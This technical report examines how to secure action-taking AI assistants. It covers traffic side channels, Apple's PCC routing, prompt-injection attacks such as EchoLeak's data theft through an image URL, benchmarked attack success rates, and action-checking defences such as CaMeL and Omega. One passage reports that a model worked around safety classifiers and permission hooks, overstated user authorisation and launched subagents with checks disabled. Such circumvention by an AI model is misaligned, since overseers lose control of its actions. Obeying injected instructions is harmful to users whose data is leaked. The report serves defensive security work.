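The projection is less certain than it sounds because a test with fewer than 12,000 unrelated questions cannot reliably distinguish a false alarm rate of zero from one in 10,000. At one in 10,000, the observer would raise about one false alarm for every target conversation on the network. If the classifier caught only a fifth of the targets, five of every six alarms would be false. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about this extrapolation. Still, an observer who watched one person over many conversations could become more confident with each alarm.

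Services can make the traffic patterns harder to read by adding random padding, sending several tokens at once or injecting fake packets. On the models that McDonald and Bar Or chose for their summary, each defence lowered a combined score of precision and recall by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points, from about 98%. Sending at least five tokens at a time worked much better on most of the other models they tried. Fake packets did not slow the answer but doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding, which McDonald and Bar Or think probably makes the current attack impractical.

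Other attacks try to recover the text itself. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), earlier work by Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of responses from token lengths and inferred the topic of 53%. *NetEcho* (2025) extends this approach to services that send tokens in groups, because the total length of each group still limits what it could contain.

A larger benchmark from September 2026 suggests that the leak is general. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which of ten models was answering (97.7% accuracy) and which of six kinds of prompt it had received (76.7%). They also identified, with up to 90.7% accuracy, which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was doing. The observer in these tests knew in advance the full list of possible models, prompt types and tasks, and where each interaction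 began and ended. The researchers also used small models that they ran themselves. Accuracy would probably be lower on a busy network with tasks the observer had never seen.

A threat model for a confidential inference service should therefore state whether the service streams its answers, and how it pads or groups them.

### What tool calls add to the leak

When an assistant acts, the destinations of its traffic can also reveal what the user is doing. If the orchestrator runs on the phone, the internet provider may see an encrypted exchange with the model, then a connection to a booking company, then one to a mail service. The provider could guess that someone is arranging a dinner without reading any of the content. If the second connection went to a clinic, the guess would be more sensitive.

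*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an observer can infer from only the domain names an agent visits and the timing of the visits. The agents ran on the user's own machine and researched questions on the web. Each query led the agent to visit 70 to 140 domains in a short time. An attack using this information recovered over 73% of what the prompt was about, by the researchers' own measure of similarity. Over several sessions, it also inferred up to 19 of 32 personal traits, a set that included gender and political ideology. It still worked when the observer could see only 60% of the domains.

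Planning a dinner involves far fewer sites, so an observer would have less information, but a connection to a booking company reveals more than a visit to an encyclopedia. Jeong and colleagues assumed that the user had no VPN or other tool for hiding domain names. A VPN would hide these names from the internet provider but expose them to the VPN company.

Current methods can often recognise an agent's general kind of task from its traffic patterns, even without network addresses, but they are much less reliable at identifying individual actions. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 3,114 runs of AI agents and hid the network addresses from their classifiers. The best of 13 methods was 72.7% accurate at identifying which of five kinds of work an agent was doing. In a further test of eight methods, traffic to the model alone gave better results than all the traffic together, but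 the methods still reached 39% to 63% accuracy using only the remaining traffic. Identifying individual steps, such as a search or a page download, was harder, with accuracies of 36% to 46% across 47 categories.

Moving the orchestrator to a data centre hides the tool calls from the user's internet provider but exposes them to the infrastructure operator. The operator sees many users' calls mixed together, which makes any one user harder to follow. But it can also see that an encrypted request arrived just before a server contacted a particular restaurant.

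Jeong and colleagues tried adding decoy prompts and limiting the range of sites an agent visits. These defences reduced the attack's effectiveness by an average of 29%, with little loss of usefulness. But decoys suit searches better than actions, since an assistant can search for restaurants the user has no interest in but should not book tables at them.

### Keeping an attacker from choosing the victim

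Intel and AMD exclude physical attackers, but Apple included them when it designed PCC. Its threat model assumes that a sophisticated attacker may break into a server and extract data while the server is processing it. For servers with its own chips, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each machine and activating a tamper switch. Apple uses a technique called target diffusion to meet PCC's non-targetability requirement.

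The phone first removes identifying details from the part of the request that the routing systems can read, and attaches one of PCC's anonymous one-time tokens. A relay run by another company then hides the phone's network address from Apple. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, suggests a small group that are likely to be free. Because it cannot identify the user, it cannot pick a compromised server for a particular person. The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.

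An attacker would have to compromise both the relay and Apple's load balancer to steer requests by network address. Apple also designed server selection so that auditors can test it statistically for bias. Apple promises the same non-targetability on Google Cloud.

The relay covers only requests to PCC. When a restaurant app on the phone makes the booking, it contacts the booking company directly, usually under the user's own name.

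### How repeated requests change the odds

Under target diffusion, an attacker must wait for a victim's request to reach a compromised server by chance. Suppose the attacker has compromised k of N servers, and each request goes to one server chosen uniformly and independently. A single request avoids the compromised servers with probability 1 − k/N, so the chance that at least one of r requests reaches a compromised server is 1 − (1 − k/N)^r.

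With 5 compromised servers among 10,000, the results are as follows.

| Requests | Chance of meeting a compromised server |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 0.25% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 92% |

These numbers are illustrative, not an estimate for PCC, but they show why an assistant that acts is more exposed than one that only answers. A person who asks for ten summaries a day makes 1,000 requests in 100 days. If each task instead takes five runs of the model, as the dinner did, they reach 1,000 in 20 days. As long as the chance of reaching a compromised server is small, making five times as many requests raises it almost as much as having five times as many compromised servers.

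Real routing would differ from this model. If all five runs of a task stay on one server, they count as a single draw, and the chance that the dinner task reaches a compromised server falls from 0.25% to 0.05%. But a compromised server would then see the entire task and could use the results of its own tool calls. Using separate servers provides less protection than one might expect, because the context grows with each step and the last server receives almost all of it.

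An attacker who can copy traffic inside the data centre is more likely to decrypt a request. The phone encrypts each request to a group of servers, so any compromised server in the group could decrypt a copy, even if another server handled the request. Apple's description does not give the group size, but with groups of ten, the chance per request would rise from 0.05% to about 0.5%, and the chance of decrypting at least one of 1,000 requests would exceed 99%.

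The formula also assumes that attackers break servers one at a time. This is true of attacks that use an interposer, since someone has to install each one. But every server runs the same code, so an attacker who can exploit a software flaw on one server may be able to exploit it on all of them. In that case k equals N, and target diffusion offers no protection.

Anonymous routing also fails to hide people's identities once a server decrypts messages that name them. The dinner messages name the host and the guests, so an attacker with one compromised server can search whatever arrives for people of interest. If the assistant is only writing a summary, the attack exposes just the text in that request. But if it has access to mail settings, one forged tool call could create a rule that forwards every future message to the attacker, who would no longer need the compromised server.

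## Controlling the step from model output to action

An attacker who has compromised a server can forge tool calls, but an outsider can sometimes trigger the same calls on an uncompromised server by writing text that the assistant will read. OpenAI describes this attack, called prompt injection, as an open challenge for the security of AI agents. The main defence outside the model is ordinary software that inspects each tool call before it runs. Confidential computing can protect that software from the infrastructure operator and let the user verify that it is running, but the software still needs good rules, which someone has to write.

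### Why a TEE runs a hijacked assistant

In a conventional web service, programmers decide in advance which operations the code can perform, and a customer's data doesn't add to them. In an assistant, the model chooses the next operation based on everything in its context. Forough and colleagues describe the model as the control plane, the part of a system that directs the other parts. Anyone who can put text into the context can therefore influence the control plane without stealing a password or a key.

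A TEE measures the model and the orchestrator when it loads them, so an invitation that arrives later does not change those measurements. If hidden text in the invitation leads the model to request the guest list, the hardware has no fault to detect.

Authentication does not solve the problem either. A signature can show which account sent an invitation, but the attacker may own that account. A conventional service would also issue a token that lists the permitted operations, whereas an assistant's authority is mostly implicit in the natural language of the system prompt, the user's request and the conversation so far. "Organise a dinner for six" grants some authority to read messages, spend money and write to people, but sets no limit on any of these. Forough and colleagues also note that a model cannot tell a legitimate instruction from an injected one by its syntax.

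Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out. Apple widens the third condition to cover any action with a side effect, because an attacker who deletes photos or spends money harms the user even if no data leaves the phone. The dinner assistant meets all three conditions over the whole task, but not every step needs all three. For instance, the part of the system that reads restaurant pages doesn't need to see the host's messages.

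### Altered parameters and altered actions

Apple distinguishes two effects of an injection. In data poisoning, the attacker influences the parameters of an action the user wanted. For example, a user asks to send a message to their mother, and the injected text changes the recipient to the attacker. In action poisoning, the attacker influences which action runs. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the model opens a malicious web page with the email's text appended to the URL.

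The two cases call for different checks. Summarizing requires no outgoing connections, so a rule that allows only the tools suited to the task would block the web page. The same rule would not protect the message to the user's mother, because the user asked to send a message. Catching an altered parameter requires comparing it with the correct value or asking someone who knows that value.

An injection can also persist after the request that introduced it, as the brewing timer in Apple's tea-party app shows. If the timer's label contains hidden instructions, the model reads them again when the user next asks about timers, even though nothing else in the context comes from a stranger. A check that considered only what the current request had read from outside would treat the later request as safe. To avoid this mistake, the phone would have to store the label's origin with the label. Apple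 concludes that even timers cannot be entirely exempt from confirmation.

### EchoLeak

In 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's email and documents. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for the model. The employee does not have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email as relevant, along with internal documents. The instructions cause the model to put sensitive text from those documents into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser displays the answer, it automatically fetches the image, which sends the text to the attacker.

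Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers and reported no affected customers. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak as evidence that such threats are operational. "Operational" is slightly strong for an attack that researchers demonstrated, but many companies were already using the product it targeted.

EchoLeak met all three of Willison's conditions. It leaked data when the browser displayed an answer, so checking only tool calls would not have caught the leak. A threat model should therefore count anything that opens a network connection as an action, including image loading and link previews in the assistant's replies.

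### How often attacks succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several model families, so an attacker may not need to know which model an assistant uses.

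Newer models resist prompt injection better. The security company Gray Swan runs a public competition, held six times between late 2025 and August 2026, with scenarios that include data theft, data destruction and unintended payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on the external prompt injection benchmark.

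The setting and the number of attempts affect the results as much as the model does. The table combines the Opus 5 results with older ones from VentureBeat and from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The tests differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
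| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% after 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | 3.7% without safeguards, 0% with them |

Attacks on Opus 4.5 had a 4.7% chance of success on a single attempt and a measured 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 99%. The difference suggests that attacks almost always fail in some scenarios but succeed quickly in others. A threat model that records only the average success rate would hide the scenarios most vulnerable to attack.

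Browsing is harder to defend than restricted coding because, as Anthropic explains, every page, advertisement and embedded document can carry instructions, and a browser agent has many ways to act on them. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, which is how a stranger would attack a dinner assistant.

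No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser scenarios, but this result depends on the two layers of a feature called Auto Mode. One scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model processes it, and the other blocks dangerous actions before they run. Without these layers, Opus 5 did worse than Sonnet 5, which let through 0.93% of attacks. Even with them, if each scenario were a single independent trial, a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with the result.

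A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who targets many users. At 0.5% per attempt, one poisoned email sent to 100,000 users of the same assistant would succeed about 500 times. The model's resistance leaves fewer attacks for an action check to stop, but people who rely on the assistant for payments or private messages still need the check.

### From model output to executed call

To invite the five guests, the model outputs a tool call as structured text, which a parser converts into a function name and arguments. The action check then allows the call, blocks it or prompts the user. If the call goes ahead, an executor adds the mail credential and contacts the mail service, and the orchestrator adds the result to the context for the model's next run.

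| Point on the path | Who could alter the call or its result |
|---|---|
| Model output | A stranger whose text is in the context, the designer through the system prompt, or an attacker running a server with forged attestation |
| Parser | The infrastructure operator if the parser runs outside a TEE, or a stranger who can exploit a parsing bug |
| Action check | Anyone who can edit its rules, and the operator if it runs outside a TEE |
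| Executor | The developer of the app or tool, malware on the same device, and the operator if it runs outside a TEE |
| Returned result | The outside service, or anyone whose text the service passes on |

If the check runs inside a TEE but the executor runs on an ordinary server, the operator can change a call after approval, for example by adding a recipient to an email. The approved call needs protection all the way to the mail service. Either the executor can run inside the TEE, or the TEE can sign the call and the mail service can verify the signature.

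Two programs can also interpret the same call differently. Suppose the structured text contains the recipient field twice, first with the guests' addresses and then with the attacker's. If the check reads the first field and the executor reads the second, the executor will send the attacker a message that the check did not approve. The orchestrator can avoid this by parsing the text once and giving the same parsed values to both. Those values must also be final. If a call refers to "the guest list", someone could edit the list after the call passes the check but before it runs.

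Some tools are too broad to check in this way. A tool that runs shell commands, for example, can perform almost any action through a single permitted function. Forough and colleagues cite an evaluation in which more than 75% of malicious shell commands ran successfully on agents without runtime isolation. A dinner assistant is easier to control if it has separate tools for searching, booking and inviting than if it has one general tool.

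A model can also get around a check without any attacker. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched subagents (copies of the model working under it) with permission checks disabled. In all these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task. They made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, but they are a good reason to run the check where the model's tools cannot change the check's settings.

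### Checks before a call runs

Apple's Foundation Models framework provides a callback named `onToolCall` for developers who build their own assistants. The framework runs this callback every time the model outputs a tool call, before the executor does anything, so one callback can cover every tool in the assistant. If the callback raises an error, the tool does not run. Apple recommends starting with deterministic controls like this because developers can audit them more easily than controls that depend on how a model interprets text.

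The callback always runs, but its protection depends on the rule inside it. Apple's sample code asks the user to confirm an order of tea and lets every other call through. The same sample assistant can post to a public feed, which Apple lists as a data-theft risk, and the callback would allow that post without asking the user. The code is only a teaching example, but a developer who copied the pattern would have an assistant in which every new tool runs unchecked until someone adds a check for it. Listing the permitted calls and blocking everything else is safer, because a tool left off the list doesn't work and somebody notices.

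Siri uses a different mechanism for app intents. Before an intent runs, the system assesses its risk by combining fixed information about the intent with the current system state, and asks the user to confirm if the combined risk is high. The fixed information comes from the schema the intent adopts, so developers get it automatically. Apple treats deleting data, sending data out and changing shared content as riskier than other effects. If the user declines, the system does not invoke the intent.

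Apple uses the current state to treat the same timer as harmless in one request and worth a confirmation in another. Apple's engineers did not explain which facts about the state count or how high the risk has to be to require one. A reviewer would have to test whether an injected change to the dinner invitation would trigger a confirmation.

Requiring the phone to be unlocked protects against another attacker, someone who is holding the user's locked phone and speaks to Siri. Each schema has a default rule on whether the phone must be unlocked. A developer can make the rule stricter, but trying to weaken it produces an error when the app is built. This control is sound against a thief, but it does not protect against a poisoned invitation that the owner's assistant reads while the phone is unlocked.

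Apple also suggests two changes to what the model reads. In spotlighting, the developer puts tags around untrusted text to tell the model that it is data. Apple classes this as probabilistic because an attacker may write text that negates the tags. In redaction, the developer replaces sensitive details with a placeholder so the model cannot leak them. Unless the developer stores these changes, they must be reapplied each time the model runs, which can be several times in one task. Redaction also works only on details that the software recognises, and an allergy mentioned in a joke is harder to recognise than a phone number.

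Engineers in Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026) similarly said that the company limits what the model is allowed to do and treats untrusted content as data. For the AI coding features in Xcode, its programming tool, Apple also lists common tools that the agent may run and asks for permission before sensitive actions.

### What a confirmation has to show

Asking the user to confirm an action is most useful against altered parameters, because the user often knows the right value when no program can determine it. It only works if the user sees the value that will be used. In Apple's sample code, the function that requests confirmation takes no information about the call. Apple expects developers to write their own version, but a developer who kept the same function signature could ask only whether to order tea, and the user wouldn't see that an attacker had changed the quantity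 from one box to fifty.

The confirmation prompt should show the exact values the action will use: the recipient's address as well as their name, the full amount, the date and the complete text of any message. The action check should build this display from the parsed call rather than from a summary written by the model, because a prompt injection that altered the call can also make the summary hide the change. Once the user agrees, the executor must use those same values, and any later change should require a new confirmation.

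The message to the user's mother shows why the address matters. An attacker might get the assistant to save a new number under the contact "Mum" in one request and send a private message to "Mum" in the next. A confirmation that showed only the name would look correct.

Even well-designed confirmation prompts become less effective with repetition. Someone who receives 20 a day will see about 7,300 in a year, nearly all of them for actions that they requested. If one of them comes from an attack, the user may already be in the habit of pressing "allow". Maloyan and Namiot's tests of AttestMCP assumed that users read each request carefully, so their results overstate how well the setting that asks the user would work in practice.

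A designer can reduce the number of questions by combining related actions. For the dinner, the assistant can ask for one confirmation that lists the restaurant, the time, the deposit and all five recipients, instead of seven confirmations. Apple's risk evaluation also reduces the number, because the assistant asks mainly about risky actions. However, the user then depends on the system's estimate of risk, and an attacker will look for harmful actions that the system rates as low-risk.

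### Information-flow control

The controls described so far examine one call at a time. Information-flow control instead tracks where each piece of data came from and limits which actions it can influence or be included in.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. For the dinner, the program might find the guests' free evenings, search for a restaurant, book it and send the invitations. A second model reads the messages and web pages but cannot call tools, and returns only values such as a date or a restaurant's name. Hidden text on a restaurant's page can corrupt a value, but it cannot add a step that forwards the host's mailbox.

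A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. When the program calls a tool, the interpreter checks these records against a policy. A policy could allow the guests' addresses to reach the mail service but keep text from Mike's message out of a restaurant search.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, while an undefended assistant completed 84%. That is a moderate drop for a guarantee that does not depend on the model resisting injections. The guarantee does not cover false information from a source, such as a restaurant lying about its menu, and someone has to write the policies and answer the questions they raise.

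*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft in which the planner can still decide its next step after seeing results. FIDES labels all data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and keeps untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass along without reading. If the planner needs information from one of these variables, an isolated model can extract an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which leaves very little room for instructions. A policy can then block an important action if untrusted text has influenced the decision to take it.

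Both designs struggle with requests that deliberately tell the assistant to follow instructions in untrusted content, such as "Do whatever Anna suggests in her email." A strict policy would block this request, while a loose one would let an attacker who has taken over Anna's account direct the assistant. In AttestMCP's tests, a strict policy that blocked all movement of data between tool servers reduced the number of completed tasks by about a third. CaMeL's smaller loss suggests that tracking individual values works better than blocking whole routes, although the two tests used different tasks and models.

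The table compares the controls for the dinner request.

| Control | Altered parameters | Altered action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback on every call | Stops those its rules describe | Stops tools not on a list | Depends on the developer's rules |
| Risk-based confirmation | Stops those the user notices | Stops those the user rejects | Missed risks and tired users |
| Device unlock | No effect on injection | No effect on injection | Designed for a thief with a locked phone |
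| Marking untrusted text | Makes success less likely | Makes success less likely | Attackers can write around the tags |
| Information-flow control | Stops flows that break a policy | Stops untrusted text from adding steps | Lost tasks and policies that someone must write |

None of these controls requires a TEE. If they run on the user's phone, the user trusts the phone directly. If they run in a data centre, the operator could switch them off, and the user would have no way of knowing.

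### Omega: an action check inside a TEE

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a research platform for running agents in the cloud under rules that the operator cannot change. Omega must isolate all sensitive computation, provide evidence about every component that influences the agent, and supervise every outside action. It runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode.

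Omega puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine and separates them with VM privilege levels, a feature of AMD's chips. If each agent had its own confidential virtual machine, each machine would take about 18 seconds to start, and a single AMD server could run only about 500 of them. An agent and its action check would also be at the same privilege level, where a compromised agent might interfere with the check.

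Level 0, the most privileged, holds a small trusted monitor that measures the software as it starts and sets the memory permissions for the levels below. Level 1 holds the orchestrator, the policy engine and the code that manages storage and the GPU. The agents and the program that runs the model are at level 2, where the hardware prevents them from accessing the memory of the levels above. An agent has no network access of its own, so it has to reach tools through the orchestrator, which applies the policy first.

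#### Rules for each call

An Omega policy is a set of conditions on a call. It can name the permitted servers and functions, restrict the arguments, limit how many times an agent calls a function, or require the user's permission. The company that supplies the agent writes a policy with blanks, and the user's software fills them in for each task. In Omega's language, a rule for the dinner might look like this:

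`book :- functionIs("book_table") ∧ le(argVal("deposit"), 50) ∧ le(numCalls("book_table"), 1)`

The rule allows a call to the booking function if the deposit is at most 50 and the agent has made no more than one booking. For each call, the policy engine extracts these fields and tests both conditions. If either is false, the engine rejects the call and returns an error to the agent, which can then try something else. Enforcement does not depend on the model following the rule or being given it as input.

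Bodea and colleagues focus on calls to tools and other agents and don't try to prevent the model from producing bad plans, because harm comes from carrying a plan out. This is sensible as long as every route out of the machine passes through the policy engine. The program that displays the assistant's answer to the user still needs its own protection against attacks like EchoLeak.

#### Evidence and the log

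A user's device first attests the platform, using evidence that covers the trusted monitor, the platform software, the orchestrator and the GPU. In the same exchange, the device and the platform agree on an encryption key. The device can then send tasks without repeating the process. For each task, Omega adds measurements of the model, its add-ons, the agent's code, both policies, the user's input and the result. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation because the platform measures only what is new.

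Before the assistant acts, the user's protection comes from the platform attestation, which shows that the machine runs software that will enforce whatever policy the user sends. The report on an individual task arrives with the result, when the restaurant already has the booking. It lets the user confirm which policy and model produced the result.

Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. They proved that if a report is valid, a genuine Omega instance computed the result and no attacker on the network learned the request or the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works. It covers only the exchange of messages, so a bug in the policy engine could still let a bad call through.

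Omega records each agent's launches, calls and policy decisions in an append-only log and returns the relevant part with the result, so a user can see, for example, that the agent tried to send a file to an unknown address and that the policy engine blocked the attempt.

#### Results against attacks

The researchers adapted MCPSecBench, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents. They gave agents access to three servers with simulated tools, put a malicious prompt into the context, and ran 20 user prompts for each kind of attack. An attack counted as successful if the agent called a forbidden tool or passed an unwanted argument to a legitimate one. The figures are averages over ten runs with the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B.

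| Attack | Example | Success without policy | Success with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Email the contents of a file of access keys | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeated calls | Buy two guitars instead of one | 90% | 0% |
| Forbidden resources | Read a file that the instructions rule out | 100% | 0% |
| Excess privilege | Show the user's credentials | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changed plan | Add 1,000 dollars to a transfer of 125 | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

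The researchers planted the malicious text directly in the context of a model with no other defence, so that there would be bad calls for the policy engine to block. The high rates without a policy are therefore not evidence that current assistants are this weak. The researchers also wrote a policy for each kind of attack in advance. The zeros show that the engine enforces a suitable rule every time, which is valuable, but they do not measure how often a developer would have thought of the rule.

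The altered transfer is the hardest case, and the policy in the test relies on the user to stop it. The agent calls the right function with the right recipient, but tries to send 1,125 dollars instead of the 125 the user requested. Omega's condition for asking permission, `userAllows`, takes the name of a function and no arguments. If users were asked only whether to allow a transfer, most would say yes because they had just requested one, so they have to see the amount. A rule in Omega's language could also fix the amount at 125 and make the question unnecessary, provided that trusted software takes the figure from the user's request before any outside text arrives.

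A blocked attack can still keep the assistant from completing its task. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal use and 71.2% with poisoned context. With the policy active, the poisoned-context figure rose to 81%, because the error message gives the model a chance to try again. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, fell from 76% to 18.3% with poisoned context and recovered only to 27.3% with the policy active. The tests did not measure how often the policies block legitimate calls when there is no attack, so their effect on everyday use is unknown.

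#### Speed

Checking a call against the policy took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time the model took to generate the call. An agent started roughly 180 times faster than one in its own confidential virtual machine, and the design used about a tenth of the memory.

In the researchers' own test on web tasks, Omega was on average 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, a lighter way of separating programs, although the paper's introduction claims that it matches unprotected systems. Those figures exclude attestation, which took 8.3 seconds for the platform and 15.6 seconds for the model. That delay would hardly matter for a task like planning a dinner, and a provider can reuse most of the attestation work between tasks.

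#### What Omega leaves out

The Omega prototype that Bodea and colleagues tested lacked the privilege levels and measured start-up central to its design. They estimated that separating the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time. None of the experiments had an agent try to break out of level 2 and change the policy engine, so the security of that separation remains untested. Omega is therefore good evidence that a policy outside the agent can block harmful calls with little overhead, but weaker evidence that a determined agent could not reach the policy.

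Omega also excludes physical attacks, side channels and denial of service, and it assumes the hardware works correctly. A host that exploited Fabricked on an unpatched AMD server could forge the attestation, and the user's device would then accept a machine that does not check actions.

The platform treats outside tools and models as untrusted until it has measured them, then assumes that they behave as measured. Bodea and colleagues therefore did not test tool poisoning, reasoning that attestation prevents it by design. Like the Confidential Computing Consortium's similar claim, this reasoning does not cover a tool whose own author wrote the misleading description, and in that case only the policy can limit the damage.

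### Proving that the check is running

The most useful thing confidential computing adds to the control of actions is that a user's device can check an assistant's limits before sending it data. An ordinary cloud provider can promise that its assistant never pays a deposit above £50 without asking, but the user cannot verify this, and an administrator could remove the limit for one account. If the limit is part of an attested policy engine, the user's device can refuse to send the dinner messages to any server that lacks it.

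The proof gives stronger protection if credentials depend on it. A key service could release the password for the host's mail account only to a TEE that runs the approved policy engine and executor together. If an operator then started a copy without the check, that assistant could draft invitations but not send them. This works only if the password is not stored anywhere else the operator can read and the executor never passes it to the model.

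Outside companies could use the same evidence. A booking service might accept larger deposits from assistants whose attestation includes a spending limit, since it would expect fewer disputed payments. The service would need to understand the policy as well as recognise its measurement, and companies would have to agree on a format for such policies.

The evidence can confirm which rule is running, but not whether the rule works. Suppose a developer limits the assistant to buying one guitar, but misspells the purchase function's name in the part of the rule that counts calls. The count stays at zero, and the assistant can buy any number of guitars. Every measurement would still match, because the developer approved the faulty rule. Someone has to test the policy with hostile calls before the user's device accepts its measurement, and again whenever the assistant gains a new tool.

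## Accounting for data and authority given to outside services

A tool call that passes every check still gives data, and sometimes authority, to the company that receives it. The restaurant search discloses facts about the party. The booking discloses more and may commit the host to a deposit. To send the invitations, the assistant also needs a credential that the mail service will accept. A threat model should treat every search, booking, message and call to another company's model as a release, and record what the recipient learns and what authority the assistant used.

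### What a TEE's confidentiality leaves out

Confidentiality inside a TEE means that outsiders learn nothing about the data beyond what the program deliberately sends them. Sending a summary back to the user's own phone reveals nothing to outsiders. To arrange the dinner, though, the program sends them a search, a booking and five invitations. Each recipient learns the content of its message and whatever it can infer from it. The query "restaurants without Sichuan pepper" does not name Mike, but a company that knew whom the host usually eats with could guess that it refers to him. Forough and colleagues leave misuse after a release to protocol design, access control and application policy.

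The entry for each release should list the recipient, the exact values, the purpose, how long the recipient may keep them, and whether anyone can reverse the release. For example, a dinner host who cancels a restaurant booking cannot retract an allergy already disclosed to the restaurant.

Whether a release is appropriate depends on the recipient as much as on the data. In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004), whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its sender, recipient and subject, the kind of information, and the terms on which people shared it. For example, an assistant can properly share Mike's allergy with the kitchen but not with an advertiser, and a hospital appointment with the patient's doctor but not with the office. A fixed list of sensitive data types cannot express these rules because it doesn't specify who may receive the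 data.

Most software permissions cannot specify which data an assistant may send to an outside service. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes permission to read a value from permission to send it. For example, an ordinary tool permission determines whether the assistant may call a booking service, but not which facts from the model's context it may put in the "special requests" field.

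### Measuring what a query reveals

Suppose a restaurant search specifies one of 8 diets, one of 16 districts and one of 4 budgets, which gives 8 × 16 × 4 = 512 possible profiles. We can measure the information the search reveals in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. If all the profiles are equally likely, the search reveals log2(8) + log2(16) + log2(4) = 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 bits.

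Such queries can reveal at most nine bits on average, and real queries usually reveal less because some choices are much more common than others. If 80% of searches specify no special diet and the other seven diets share the remaining 20% equally, the diet field reveals about 1.3 bits on average instead of 3. But a search for one of the seven rarer diets reveals about 5.1 bits, because only one search in 35 specifies that diet. The average can therefore understate how much a query reveals about an unusual person.

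Counting bits is useful for comparing versions of a query and for seeing how several queries combine, but the count does not measure harm. Whether a guest is pregnant is at most one bit on average, yet revealing it may do far more harm than revealing the district and the budget together.

### How releases add up

In a city of a million people, about 1,950 fit a profile shared by one person in 512. If a later search by the same user adds a fact with 32 equally likely values, such as the area where they work, about 61 people remain. A third fact with 64 equally likely values would leave about one. Each search looks harmless, but together the three reveal 9 + 5 + 6 = 20 bits, which is enough to single out one person in a million. Repeating a search adds nothing to the profile, but it shows that the user is still looking.

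This arithmetic assumes that the facts are independent and that the search company can tell that the searches came from the same person. Apple does not link Siri's web queries to an account, but a name in the text of those queries could still show that they came from the same person.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of accumulation with business documents. Its agents answered chains of questions by searching a company's private files and the public web. A second model received only the web queries and tried to work out what the private files contained. In one example, an agent searches twice for a grocer's traffic growth in 2020, then for something else that involves the figure 15%. An observer can infer that the grocer's traffic grew by 15%, although no single query states it.

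The original small model leaked private information in 34.0% of tasks. Training it only to answer better raised that to 51.8%, partly because it searched more. When training also penalised queries that revealed private information, leakage fell to 6.5%, and the share of question chains the model answered completely rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. This retrained model searched more often than the original but named the company in 16.8% of its queries, down from 42.9%. The observer saw every query in order, so an observer that saw only some of them would learn less.

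If an assistant adds new random noise each time it reports a value, such as the host's budget, the recipient can learn more with each query by averaging the answers. According to *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026), the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(q+1) after q extra queries, so 15 extra queries cut it to a quarter. The assistant can prevent this by choosing one noisy value and reusing it.

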